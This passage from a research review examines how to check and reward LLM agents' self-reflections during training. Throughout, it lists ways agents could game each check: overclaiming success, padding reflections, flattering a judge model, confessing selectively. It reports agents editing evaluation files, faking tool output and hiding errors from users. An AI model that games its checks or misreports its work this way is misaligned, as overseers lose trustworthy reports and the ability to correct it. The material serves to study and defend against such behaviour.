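The method's effect is also hard to separate from the effects of data and computation. Before Agent-Reflex's training began, nine models had attempted more than 33,000 tasks. Dong and colleagues took most of their baseline scores from other papers, whose methods used different amounts of data.

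Most of the trained models have between 4 and 12 billion parameters and may benefit from almost any relevant practice. NoisyAgent's gain held at 32 billion parameters, which is encouraging. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 still have failures on desktop tasks, so larger models have room to improve, but these studies don't show how much the same training would help them.

Simulated failures can also teach agents to rely too much on retrying. Agent-Reflex's program decides separately for each tool result whether to replace it with an error, so an agent that tries again avoids a simulated error 80% of the time. A real server that has just failed is likely to fail again. *Bench2Robust* avoids this problem by blocking some tools for the whole task.

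### An experiment to isolate reflection

None of these studies shows how much the written plans or reflections contribute. An agent that trains on a recovery learns from both its words and its actions, and the actions alone might be enough. To find out, researchers could collect recoveries in which an agent meets a problem, writes a reflection and completes the task. They could then train four copies of one model, with the same tasks and number of updates:

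1. on ordinary successes
2. on the recoveries with the reflections deleted
3. on the recoveries with the reflections intact
4. on the recoveries with each reflection replaced by one of similar length from another task.

Comparing the first two copies would show how much practicing recovery helps, and comparing the second and third would show how much reflections add. If the fourth did as well as the third, the presence of extra text would matter more than its content. All four copies should then receive the same reinforcement learning with an outcome reward, since reflections might be useful mainly as a starting point for it. The same design would work for planning, with sub-goals in place of reflections.

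The tests should cover all four kinds of robustness: new kinds of task, unfamiliar tool failures with and without error messages, restarts from the agent's own mistakes, and repeated runs. They should check whether the agent repaired the error and whether it finished the task. Reliably detecting an improvement from 40% to 45% would take about 1,500 separate test tasks per copy. Researchers would also need to repeat the training several times, because results can vary a lot between training runs.

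Hu and colleagues in effect compared the first copy with the third and found a large difference. The second and third have still not been compared. If those two did equally well, developers could train agents on repairs alone and avoid shaping the text that overseers rely on.

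## How reflection quality can be checked during training

Developers who train an agent to write reflections need to tell good ones from bad ones while training is running. Otherwise they may spend the whole run rewarding the wrong text. A good reflection does five jobs. If the mug agent has put a dirty mug in the coffee machine, it should:

1. notice the error, even though the machine accepted the mug
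2. locate it, at the point where the agent went past the sink
3. explain it, by saying that the task asks for a clean mug and this one is dirty
4. propose a usable change, such as taking the mug out and washing it
5. report honestly, by telling the user what happened.

A reflection can do some of these jobs and fail at others. In Retroformer, for example, the small model gave a false account of what the actor had found, but its advice still helped. RLVMR's rules mainly check whether a better action followed, and LoongReflect's teacher mainly judges whether to continue or go back. Other checks cover other jobs, and each has weaknesses.

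### Self-assessment: does the agent know whether it succeeded?

The check that needs the least compute is to have the agent predict whether its attempt succeeded, then compare the prediction with the real outcome. This adds only a few extra tokens, but it tests only whether the agent noticed that something was wrong.

Plain accuracy is a poor measure of this. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time can be right 80% of the time by always predicting success. A better measure gives successes and failures equal weight:

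$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[P(\text{predicts success} \mid \text{success}) + P(\text{predicts failure} \mid \text{failure})\big]$$

The agent that always predicts success gets 100% on the first term and 0% on the second, so it scores 50%, the same as a coin toss.

#### RetroAgent's three outputs

*RetroAgent* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) turned self-assessment into a training reward. After each attempt, the agent writes a reflection with three parts: a progress score $\phi$ between 0 and 1, a prediction $c$ of success or failure, and a lesson for later attempts.

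The progress score estimates how much of the task the agent completed. If the mug agent found a mug and picked it up but never washed or placed it, it has done two of four parts, so $\phi = 0.5$. The program turns this score into a small extra reward for the attempt:

$$R^{\text{int}} = \max(0,\; \phi - \Phi)$$

$\Phi$ is the best success rate that any earlier group of eight attempts achieved on the same task. If the best group succeeded a quarter of the time, a half-finished attempt earns 0.25. Once a group has succeeded half the time, the same attempt earns nothing, so the agent can't keep earning reward for the same partial progress as its best success rate rises.

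The prediction earns its own reward:

$$R^{\text{reflect}} = \begin{cases} R^{\text{task}} & \text{if the prediction was right} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Zhang, Liu and colleagues set the task reward to 10 for a success and 0 for a failure. Correctly predicting failure therefore earns nothing, the same as wrongly predicting success. An agent can get the highest reward available by predicting success every time, without ever learning to notice signs of failure such as a dirty mug.

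Zhang, Liu and colleagues say they multiplied the prediction reward by the task reward to keep the two on the same scale. A fixed reward of 10 for every correct prediction would also do that, and it would be safe here because the prediction reward trains only the reflection. If it also trained the actions, an agent might fail on purpose, since obvious failures are easy to predict.

A fixed reward would still favor predicting the more common outcome, but weighting the rewards can correct this. For an agent that succeeds 80% of the time, the program could give a reward of 0.625 for correctly predicting success and 2.5 for correctly predicting failure. Always predicting success or always predicting failure would then average 0.5, and perfect predictions would average 1.

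The published accuracy curve doesn't show whether the agent learned to overclaim. During training on WebShop, accuracy dipped at first and then rose steadily. But the agent was also succeeding more often, so an agent that always predicted success would have become more accurate too. Separate accuracy figures for successful and failed attempts would show whether the agent got better at judging its attempts or just predicted success more often.

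#### What happens to the lesson

The reward doesn't depend on whether the lesson is true or useful. When a prediction of success is right, training makes every token of the reflection more likely, including the lesson. The same applies to the progress score.

An inflated progress score could affect what the agent learns, even though it adds at most 1 to an attempt's reward, compared with 10 for success. If all eight attempts at a task fail, GRPO compares them on whatever reward differences remain, and the agent's own scores could then determine which failures it learns from.

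The program does check lessons later, when it reuses them. It stores each one in a memory and gives four of the eight attempts at each new task some lessons from similar tasks. It chooses the lessons with the highest score:

$$S = 0.7\,s + 0.3\left(u + \sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n}}\right)$$

Here $s$ is the similarity between the two tasks, $u$ is the lesson's utility, $n$ is the number of times the program has used the lesson, and $N$ is the total number of uses of all lessons. The square root makes rarely used lessons more likely to be chosen, much as Agent-R's search does for rarely tried actions. Utility starts at 0.5 and, after each attempt that uses the lesson, moves 5% of the way toward that attempt's result.

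On WebShop, choosing lessons by similarity and utility alone lowered the success rate from 74.7% to 69.5%, while adding the bonus for neglected lessons raised it to 78.6%.

Utility measures how often attempts succeed with a lesson, not how much the lesson helps. If the agent already solves 90% of the tasks where a lesson comes up, even a useless lesson will end up with a utility near 0.9. RetroAgent already runs half of its eight attempts at each task without lessons, so it could get a fairer measure by comparing success rates with and without them.

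#### RetroAgent's results

The table shows success rates in percent for Qwen2.5 7B. In the untrained version, the program gives the agent the outcome and an attempt that ended differently, but the agent's reflections aren't trained. In the trained version, the agent has to judge the outcome from its own attempt.

| Method | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | Minesweeper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 77.3 | 66.9 | 11.2 | 39.3 |
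| LaMer | 82.3 | 61.7 | 14.3 | 33.3 |
| GiGPO | 90.8 | 72.8 | 21.9 | 41.1 |
| RetroAgent, untrained reflection | 91.7 | 78.9 | 32.6 | 47.9 |
| RetroAgent, trained reflection | 95.6 | 82.3 | 38.3 | 48.2 |

Training the reflections helped on all four tasks, though only slightly on Minesweeper. With Llama 3.1 8B, however, this training raised the success rate from 71.9% to 80.5% on WebShop but lowered it from 39.1% to 24.5% on Sokoban. Zhang, Liu and colleagues suspect that learning to reflect interfered with learning to act.

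About half of RetroAgent's lead over GRPO on WebShop comes from a change in how GRPO adds up the reward over an attempt's steps, not from reflection. That change alone raised success from 66.9% to 74.7%. The lessons seem to account for much of the rest, because removing them at test time lowered the trained version's success rate from 82.3% to 77.1%.

The reflection reward also seems to help. Success on WebShop was 82.3% with the reward at full weight and 75.8% with its weight set to zero. This doesn't show that the agent became better at judging itself. The reward reinforces only reflections on successful attempts, so it resembles training the agent on accounts of its successes. Light and colleagues found that training on an agent's own accounts can help without any reward.

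The accuracy of an agent's self-assessment is also not a good substitute for measuring whether its reflections help. When the trained version could compare its attempt with another one, its predictions became the most accurate of the three versions tested, but its success rate fell to 77.1%. Zhang, Liu and colleagues suggest that the agent learned to guess the outcome from the differences between the attempts instead of learning to evaluate one attempt.

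### Uplift: does the reflection help?

Retry-based rewards also count successes that would have happened without the reflection. Uplift subtracts them:

$$\text{uplift} = P(\text{success} \mid \text{retry with the reflection}) - P(\text{success} \mid \text{retry without it})$$

This tests whether the proposed change is usable.

Suppose the mug agent fails and writes two reflections, A and B. The program runs eight retries with A, eight with B and eight with neither. Six retries succeed with A, two with B and two with neither. The estimated uplift is $6/8 - 2/8 = 50$ percentage points for A and zero for B.

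Eight retries leave a great deal of doubt about both numbers. The standard error of A's uplift is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.75 \times 0.25}{8} + \frac{0.25 \times 0.75}{8}} \approx 0.22$$

or 22 points. A 95% confidence interval suited to small samples runs from about 2 to 75 points for A, and from −38 to +38 for B. Even if A made no difference at all, a gap this wide in one direction or the other would appear about 13% of the time. B could be quite helpful or quite harmful.

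These errors tend to average out over a long training run, unless a few lucky retries have too much influence on the updates. *When Denser Credit Is Not Enough* describes this problem in GiGPO. When GiGPO has few attempts to compare, it can assign oversized advantages to rare but lucky actions, and training becomes unstable in its later stages. The paper's method, ECPO, calibrates the credit for each step before updating the model.

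A simple way to apply the same idea to uplift is to multiply the estimate by $n/(n+k)$, where $n$ is the number of retries and $k$ is a constant. With $n = 8$ and $k = 8$, A's 50 points become 25. With 72 retries they would become 45, because the evidence is stronger.

Measuring uplift takes fewer retries if all the reflections on one failure are compared with the same eight retries made without a reflection. The program can also measure uplift on only a sample of failures and use the result to monitor training instead of rewarding every reflection. Both approaches still need an environment that can be reset.

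An agent can score well by writing the answer in its reflection, as with other rewards based on retries. This helps it less if some of the retries use a similar task instead of the same one. The agent can also raise the measured uplift from its reflections by getting worse at retries without them. If the same model writes the reflections and makes the retries, training might make it depend on its own notes. A frozen copy of the agent can make the retries instead, so that its ability without a reflection stays fixed.

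Some retries should use a reflection of similar length from an unrelated task, to check whether any benefit comes from the real reflection's content.

Uplift doesn't measure whether a reflection is true. "The sink is broken, so use the other one" would get full credit if it led the agent to a working sink, even if the first one worked too.

### Counterfactual credit: would the attempt have succeeded without this step?

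The same comparison works for a single step in the middle of an attempt. The program removes or changes the step, lets the agent carry on, and compares the results. Meng (2026), in *Policy-Conditioned Counterfactual Credit for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning of Long-Horizon Language Agents*, uses this to decide which steps deserve credit:

$$\Delta = E[Y \mid h, a] - E[Y \mid h, a']$$

$h$ is everything that happened before the step, $a$ is the step, $a'$ is its replacement, and $Y$ is the verified success of the finished attempt, from 0 to 1. A frozen copy of the agent completes the attempt after either $a$ or $a'$, and the program replaces this copy with a newer one every 200 updates.

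The program tries four kinds of change: deleting the step, paraphrasing it, substituting different evidence, and altering a tool's output. Suppose the mug agent has written "This mug is dirty, so I should wash it", and the four changes lower its chance of success by 30, 0, 20 and 10 percentage points. The method gives them weights of 0.25, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.25, so the step's total credit is

$$0.25(0.30) + 0.20(0) + 0.30(0.20) + 0.25(0.10) = 0.16$$

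The positive weight on paraphrasing is odd. If the agent does worse after a paraphrase that keeps the reflection's meaning, the exact wording mattered, and that doesn't make a reflection better.

#### Getting an estimate from a few continuations

Each change gets only four continuations, so the raw comparison is noisy. Meng therefore trains a second model, $m$, to predict success, then corrects its predictions with the results:

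$$\hat\Delta = \frac{1}{q}\Big[m(h,a) - m(h,a') + \rho\,\big(Y - m(h,a)\big) - \rho'\,\big(Y' - m(h,a')\big)\Big]$$

$Y$ and $Y'$ are the results with the original and the changed step. The weights $\rho$ and $\rho'$ correct for continuations that came from a different version of the agent. The program examines at most eight steps, and $q$ is the probability that it chose this one. Dividing by $q$ gives extra weight to rarely chosen steps, so the selection doesn't bias the average.

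Suppose the model predicts a 60% chance of success with the reflection and 40% without it, and the agent then succeeds with it and fails without it. If both weights are 0.5, the bracket is $0.2 + 0.5(0.4) - 0.5(-0.4) = 0.6$. If the program had a 50% chance of choosing this step, the estimate is $0.6/0.5 = 1.2$. A real effect can't exceed 1, but such estimates can still be right on average, and the program limits their size before using them as a reward.

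#### The fall in reward hacking

Meng trained Qwen2.5 7B on long-document questions, ALFWorld, ScienceWorld, and web and tool tasks. The agent could also cheat, for example by editing the files that evaluate its work, faking a tool's output or answering without evidence. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed and the percentage of attempts that involved reward hacking.

| Method | Tasks completed | Hacking, by detector | Hacking, by human audit |
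|---|---|---|---|
| Same amount of computation, no counterfactual credit | 71.8 | 11.7 | 12.3 |
| Same continuations, ordinary process reward | 75.4 | 7.2 | 8.1 |
| Counterfactual credit | 78.9 | 3.9 | 4.6 |

The last two rows are the most informative comparison, because both methods used the same changed steps, continuations and checks but differed in how they turned this information into credit. Measured hacking fell from 7.2% to 3.9%. It also fell from 10.2% to 6.4% on types of hacking that the detector had not trained on, and from 10.8% to 7.1% when another model wrote prompts designed to help hacking escape detection.

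The human audit matters more than the detector because the detector wrongly flagged 3% to 4% of clean attempts. Most of the 3.9% it flagged could therefore be false alarms. Three reviewers who didn't know which method produced each attempt checked a sample of 600 attempts and found a similar drop.

All three methods in the table also penalized the agent when it exceeded set limits on tampering, unsupported claims, skipped checks and other problems. Removing these penalties raised hacking from 3.9% to 12.9%, while removing the counterfactual reward raised it to 8.8%. For preventing hacking, a developer who could use only one of the two would do better with the penalties.

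Meng gives two different sets of results for the same test of how often to refresh the frozen copy. The method also supposedly takes 3.9 times as much compute as supervised fine-tuning. But if the limit of eight steps applies to each attempt, four kinds of change per step and four continuations per change would make 128 continuations, which seems too many for that amount of compute. The results are promising, but someone else needs to repeat them.

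The paper reports results for whole attempts, so it doesn't show how well the method picks out good reflections. Redundancy is one likely difficulty. If the agent writes twice that the mug is dirty, deleting either sentence changes nothing, so neither gets credit. A correct reflection also gets no credit if the frozen copy can't act on it. An agent could also learn to put a detail it needs in only one place, so that deleting that text always hurts performance.

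### Grading by rubric: is the explanation right?

Uplift and counterfactual credit can both reward a false explanation, so the explanation itself must be compared with the record. People can do this, but not for thousands of reflections a day. A rubric breaks the judgment into small questions that a language model can answer instead.

*ParaRecover* (Guan, Yin and Shen, 2026) tests agents on 10,626 situations in which an agent's plan has gone wrong. Each plan is a network of tool calls, some of which can run at the same time while others must wait for earlier results. The agent writes a reflection and a new plan. The error is in the latest round in the easier situations, while in the harder ones earlier errors have spread or several errors have combined.

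The rubric has 15 items in three groups, nearly all scored 0, 0.5 or 1:

| Group | What the five items cover |
|---|---|
| Structural integrity | The new plan matches the reasoning, puts steps in a valid order, uses tools correctly, tracks what is done, and can run |
| Diagnostic reasoning | The reflection describes the old plan and tool results accurately, finds the root cause, identifies which later steps it affects, and gives enough evidence |
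| Evolutionary strategy | The new plan changes no more than it must, repairs related faults, keeps to the goal, adds only necessary steps, and finishes efficiently |

The diagnostic items assess whether a reflection locates and explains an error, which the other checks mostly leave out. A reflection consisting only of "the tool call failed" would score badly on root cause if the failure came from a wrong dependency two rounds earlier.

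A program computes the efficiency item. A plan that fails scores zero, and one that succeeds scores $\min(1, G/T)$, where $G$ is the fewest rounds needed and $T$ is the number taken. For example, a successful plan that takes five rounds when four would be enough scores 0.8.

Most of the differences measured with the rubric did not show up in final task success. All 17 model versions completed at least 88% of the tasks, but none averaged more than 70 out of 100 on the rubric. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, with 69.2 on the easier situations and 66.9 on the harder ones. Guan and colleagues examined two models by error type, and both were worst at diagnosing redundant tool calls, which usually produce no failure message.

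#### How far to trust the judge

DeepSeek-V4-Flash judged 13 of the 15 items. Guan and colleagues compared its scores with human scores on 400 examples of each item, and they matched exactly 81% of the time. If its disagreements were independent, it would match the human scores on all 13 items for about 6% of reflections. Averaging over many items and reflections reduces the effect of many of these mistakes, so the judge is better suited to comparing models than to deciding whether a particular reflection is good.

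The 81% may also be somewhat too high, because the researchers refined the judge's instructions using the human scores. The judge scored reflections too high on whether they gave enough evidence, averaging 0.40 where people averaged 0.33. A second judge, GPT-4o, gave similar average scores and ranked the models in nearly the same order. This makes bias toward one family of models less likely, but both judges could be making the same mistakes.

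#### The rubric as a training signal

Guan and colleagues then used the rubric to train Qwen3-8B, first fine-tuning it on 4,924 attempts that scored above 10 out of 15. Next, they collected 3,187 pairs of attempts at the same task whose scores differed by more than 5 points, and used direct preference optimization (DPO) to train the model to favor the higher-scoring attempt in each pair.

| Measure, easier situations | Before | After fine-tuning | After DPO |
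|---|---|---|---|
| Average rubric score | 43.9 | 44.9 | 49.1 |
| Diagnostic reasoning | 57.8 | 58.4 | 62.7 |
| Tool-use efficiency | 20.4 | 21.3 | 26.2 |
| Plans that could not run | 10.3 | 6.7 | 5.9 |
| Tasks completed | 91.8 | 92.4 | 94.3 |

The last three rows don't depend on the judge, so the model didn't just learn to raise the judge's scores. The results were similar in the harder situations. But Guan and colleagues didn't compare the rubric with pairs chosen by outcome alone, which might have done as well on task completion.

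Using DPO probably also reduced the risk of the agent gaming the judge. The judge scored a fixed set of attempts, and people cleaned the pairs before training. In reinforcement learning, the judge would keep scoring new reflections as the agent wrote them, so training would reinforce whatever the judge overrates. The agent might learn to quote tool results at length, or to list every later step as possibly affected. The 81% agreement between people and the judge would then tell us little, because it was measured on text that hadn't been optimized to fool the judge.

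### Honest reporting: does the agent admit what went wrong?

An agent can find and repair an error and still hide it from the user. In *SecondChance*, all but one of the models rarely told the user about an error unless they had a plan to repair it. Measuring uplift or counterfactual credit would not detect this, because the agent reports to the user after the work is finished.

Rewarding honesty is difficult because an agent can lose more reward than it gains by admitting what it did. Suppose the mug agent secretly marks its task as complete and earns a task reward of 1. An honest report would earn 0.3, but if the grader reads it and takes back the task reward, the agent ends up with 0.3 instead of 1, so training will favor staying silent.

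The solution is to keep the two rewards apart. The task reward depends on the work and ignores the report. The report's reward depends on whether the report is true and ignores how good the work was. Training applies each reward only to its own text:

$$A_{\text{actions}} \text{ from } R_{\text{task}}, \qquad A_{\text{report}} \text{ from } R_{\text{honesty}}$$

The agent now gets the 0.3 for admitting what it did and loses nothing by it. The separation also matters because, if the honesty reward trained the actions, the agent could misbehave to have something to admit.

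OpenAI used this separation in its work on "confessions", published in December 2025. It trained a model to write an account of its own failings after giving its answer, and rewarded the account only for honesty. The model often reported misbehavior that its answer had concealed, and training modestly improved its honesty.

The design has a built-in weakness, because the agent still earns task reward for undetected cheating. Honest reports let developers see the cheating and fix the tasks or the tests, but if developers subtract reward for each admission, they restore the agent's incentive to hide it.

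Scoring the report also requires knowing what actually happened. This is easiest when researchers have planted an error or a program has logged the misconduct. If the grader is another model that sees only the agent's actions, the agent can learn to admit only what the grader can see.

An agent could also confess to everything. Suppose it made ten errors and its reports list 30, including nine of the real ones. It has admitted 90% of its errors, but only 30% of its admissions are true. A common way to combine the two is

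$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.9 \times 0.3}{0.9 + 0.3} = 0.45$$

which is much lower than the 0.9 it would earn if only omissions counted.

Even an honest report leaves out errors that the agent didn't detect. For example, an agent that misclassifies a dirty mug as clean will report that the mug is clean.

### The checks side by side

| Check | What it measures | Extra cost | What it leaves untested | How an agent could game it |
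|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment | Balanced accuracy of the agent's predictions of success | A few tokens | The cause of the error and the repair | Always predict success, if correct predictions of failure earn nothing |
| Uplift | Success on retries with the reflection, minus success without it | Many retries in an environment that can be reset | Whether the explanation is true | Write down the answer, or get worse without a reflection |
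| Counterfactual credit | Success with the original step, minus success with a changed one | About 3.9 times supervised fine-tuning, according to Meng | Reflections that repeat each other or that the frozen copy can't use | Put a needed detail in only one place |
| Rubric | Average score on specific questions about the text | One or more calls to a judge model | Whether the reflection changes what the agent does | Imitate the features that the judge overrates |
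| Honest reporting | The share of errors admitted and the share of admissions that are true | Errors with a known answer, plus a grader | Errors that the agent never noticed | Confess to everything, or only to what the grader can see |

Two checks work better together than either does alone because they have different weaknesses. A reflection that contains the answer may have a high uplift but will give little evidence of a cause, while one that flatters the judge may score well on the rubric but will have no uplift. It seems sensible to reward at most one or two of these measures and keep at least one out of the reward, so that it stays trustworthy as a test.

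### Monitoring a training run

Developers can apply these measures together each time they save a copy of the model. The numbers below are reasonable starting points, not established standards.

Developers can check reflection by testing the agent on about 200 partly finished attempts that contain a known error, set aside before training starts and never trained on. Most of the errors should be silent, and some should be the agent's own mistakes, because models are often worse at finding errors in their own text. The test should record separately how often the agent notices, locates, repairs and reports the error. With 200 attempts, a detection rate of 80% has a standard error of about 3 points, so a 2-point difference between two copies of the agent could easily be chance.

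To measure false alarms, trainers can set aside another 200 attempts without errors and record how often the agent claims to have found one. Even a low false-alarm rate matters because most steps are correct. Suppose 5% of steps contain an error, and the agent flags 80% of those and 10% of the correct steps. Out of 1,000 steps, it flags 40 errors and 95 correct steps, so about 70% of its warnings are wrong. A higher detection rate therefore shows better reflection only if the false-alarm rate hasn't risen too.

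Developers can track how long the reflections are, how many the agent writes per attempt, and how often it repeats the same phrases. Reflections that grow longer while uplift stays flat are probably padding. To catch reflections that are varied but generic, a model can try to match each one to its task, as in *RAGEN-2*.

In a human audit, people read a sample of about 100 reflections alongside the full record, without knowing the reward or which copy of the model wrote each one. Half the sample should be random, and half should be the reflections with the highest rewards, since reward hacking will be most common there. The readers should check whether the events described happened and whether the stated cause is right. Two people should read some of the same reflections to show how much of any disagreement with the judge is ordinary human disagreement.

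The clearest warning sign is a rewarded measure that keeps improving while the others don't. If the judge's scores rise for several copies in a row but uplift and the detection of planted errors don't, developers should stop the run and read the highest-scoring reflections before continuing. Even if an audit finds no invented evidence in 100 randomly chosen reflections, the true rate could still be as high as 3%.
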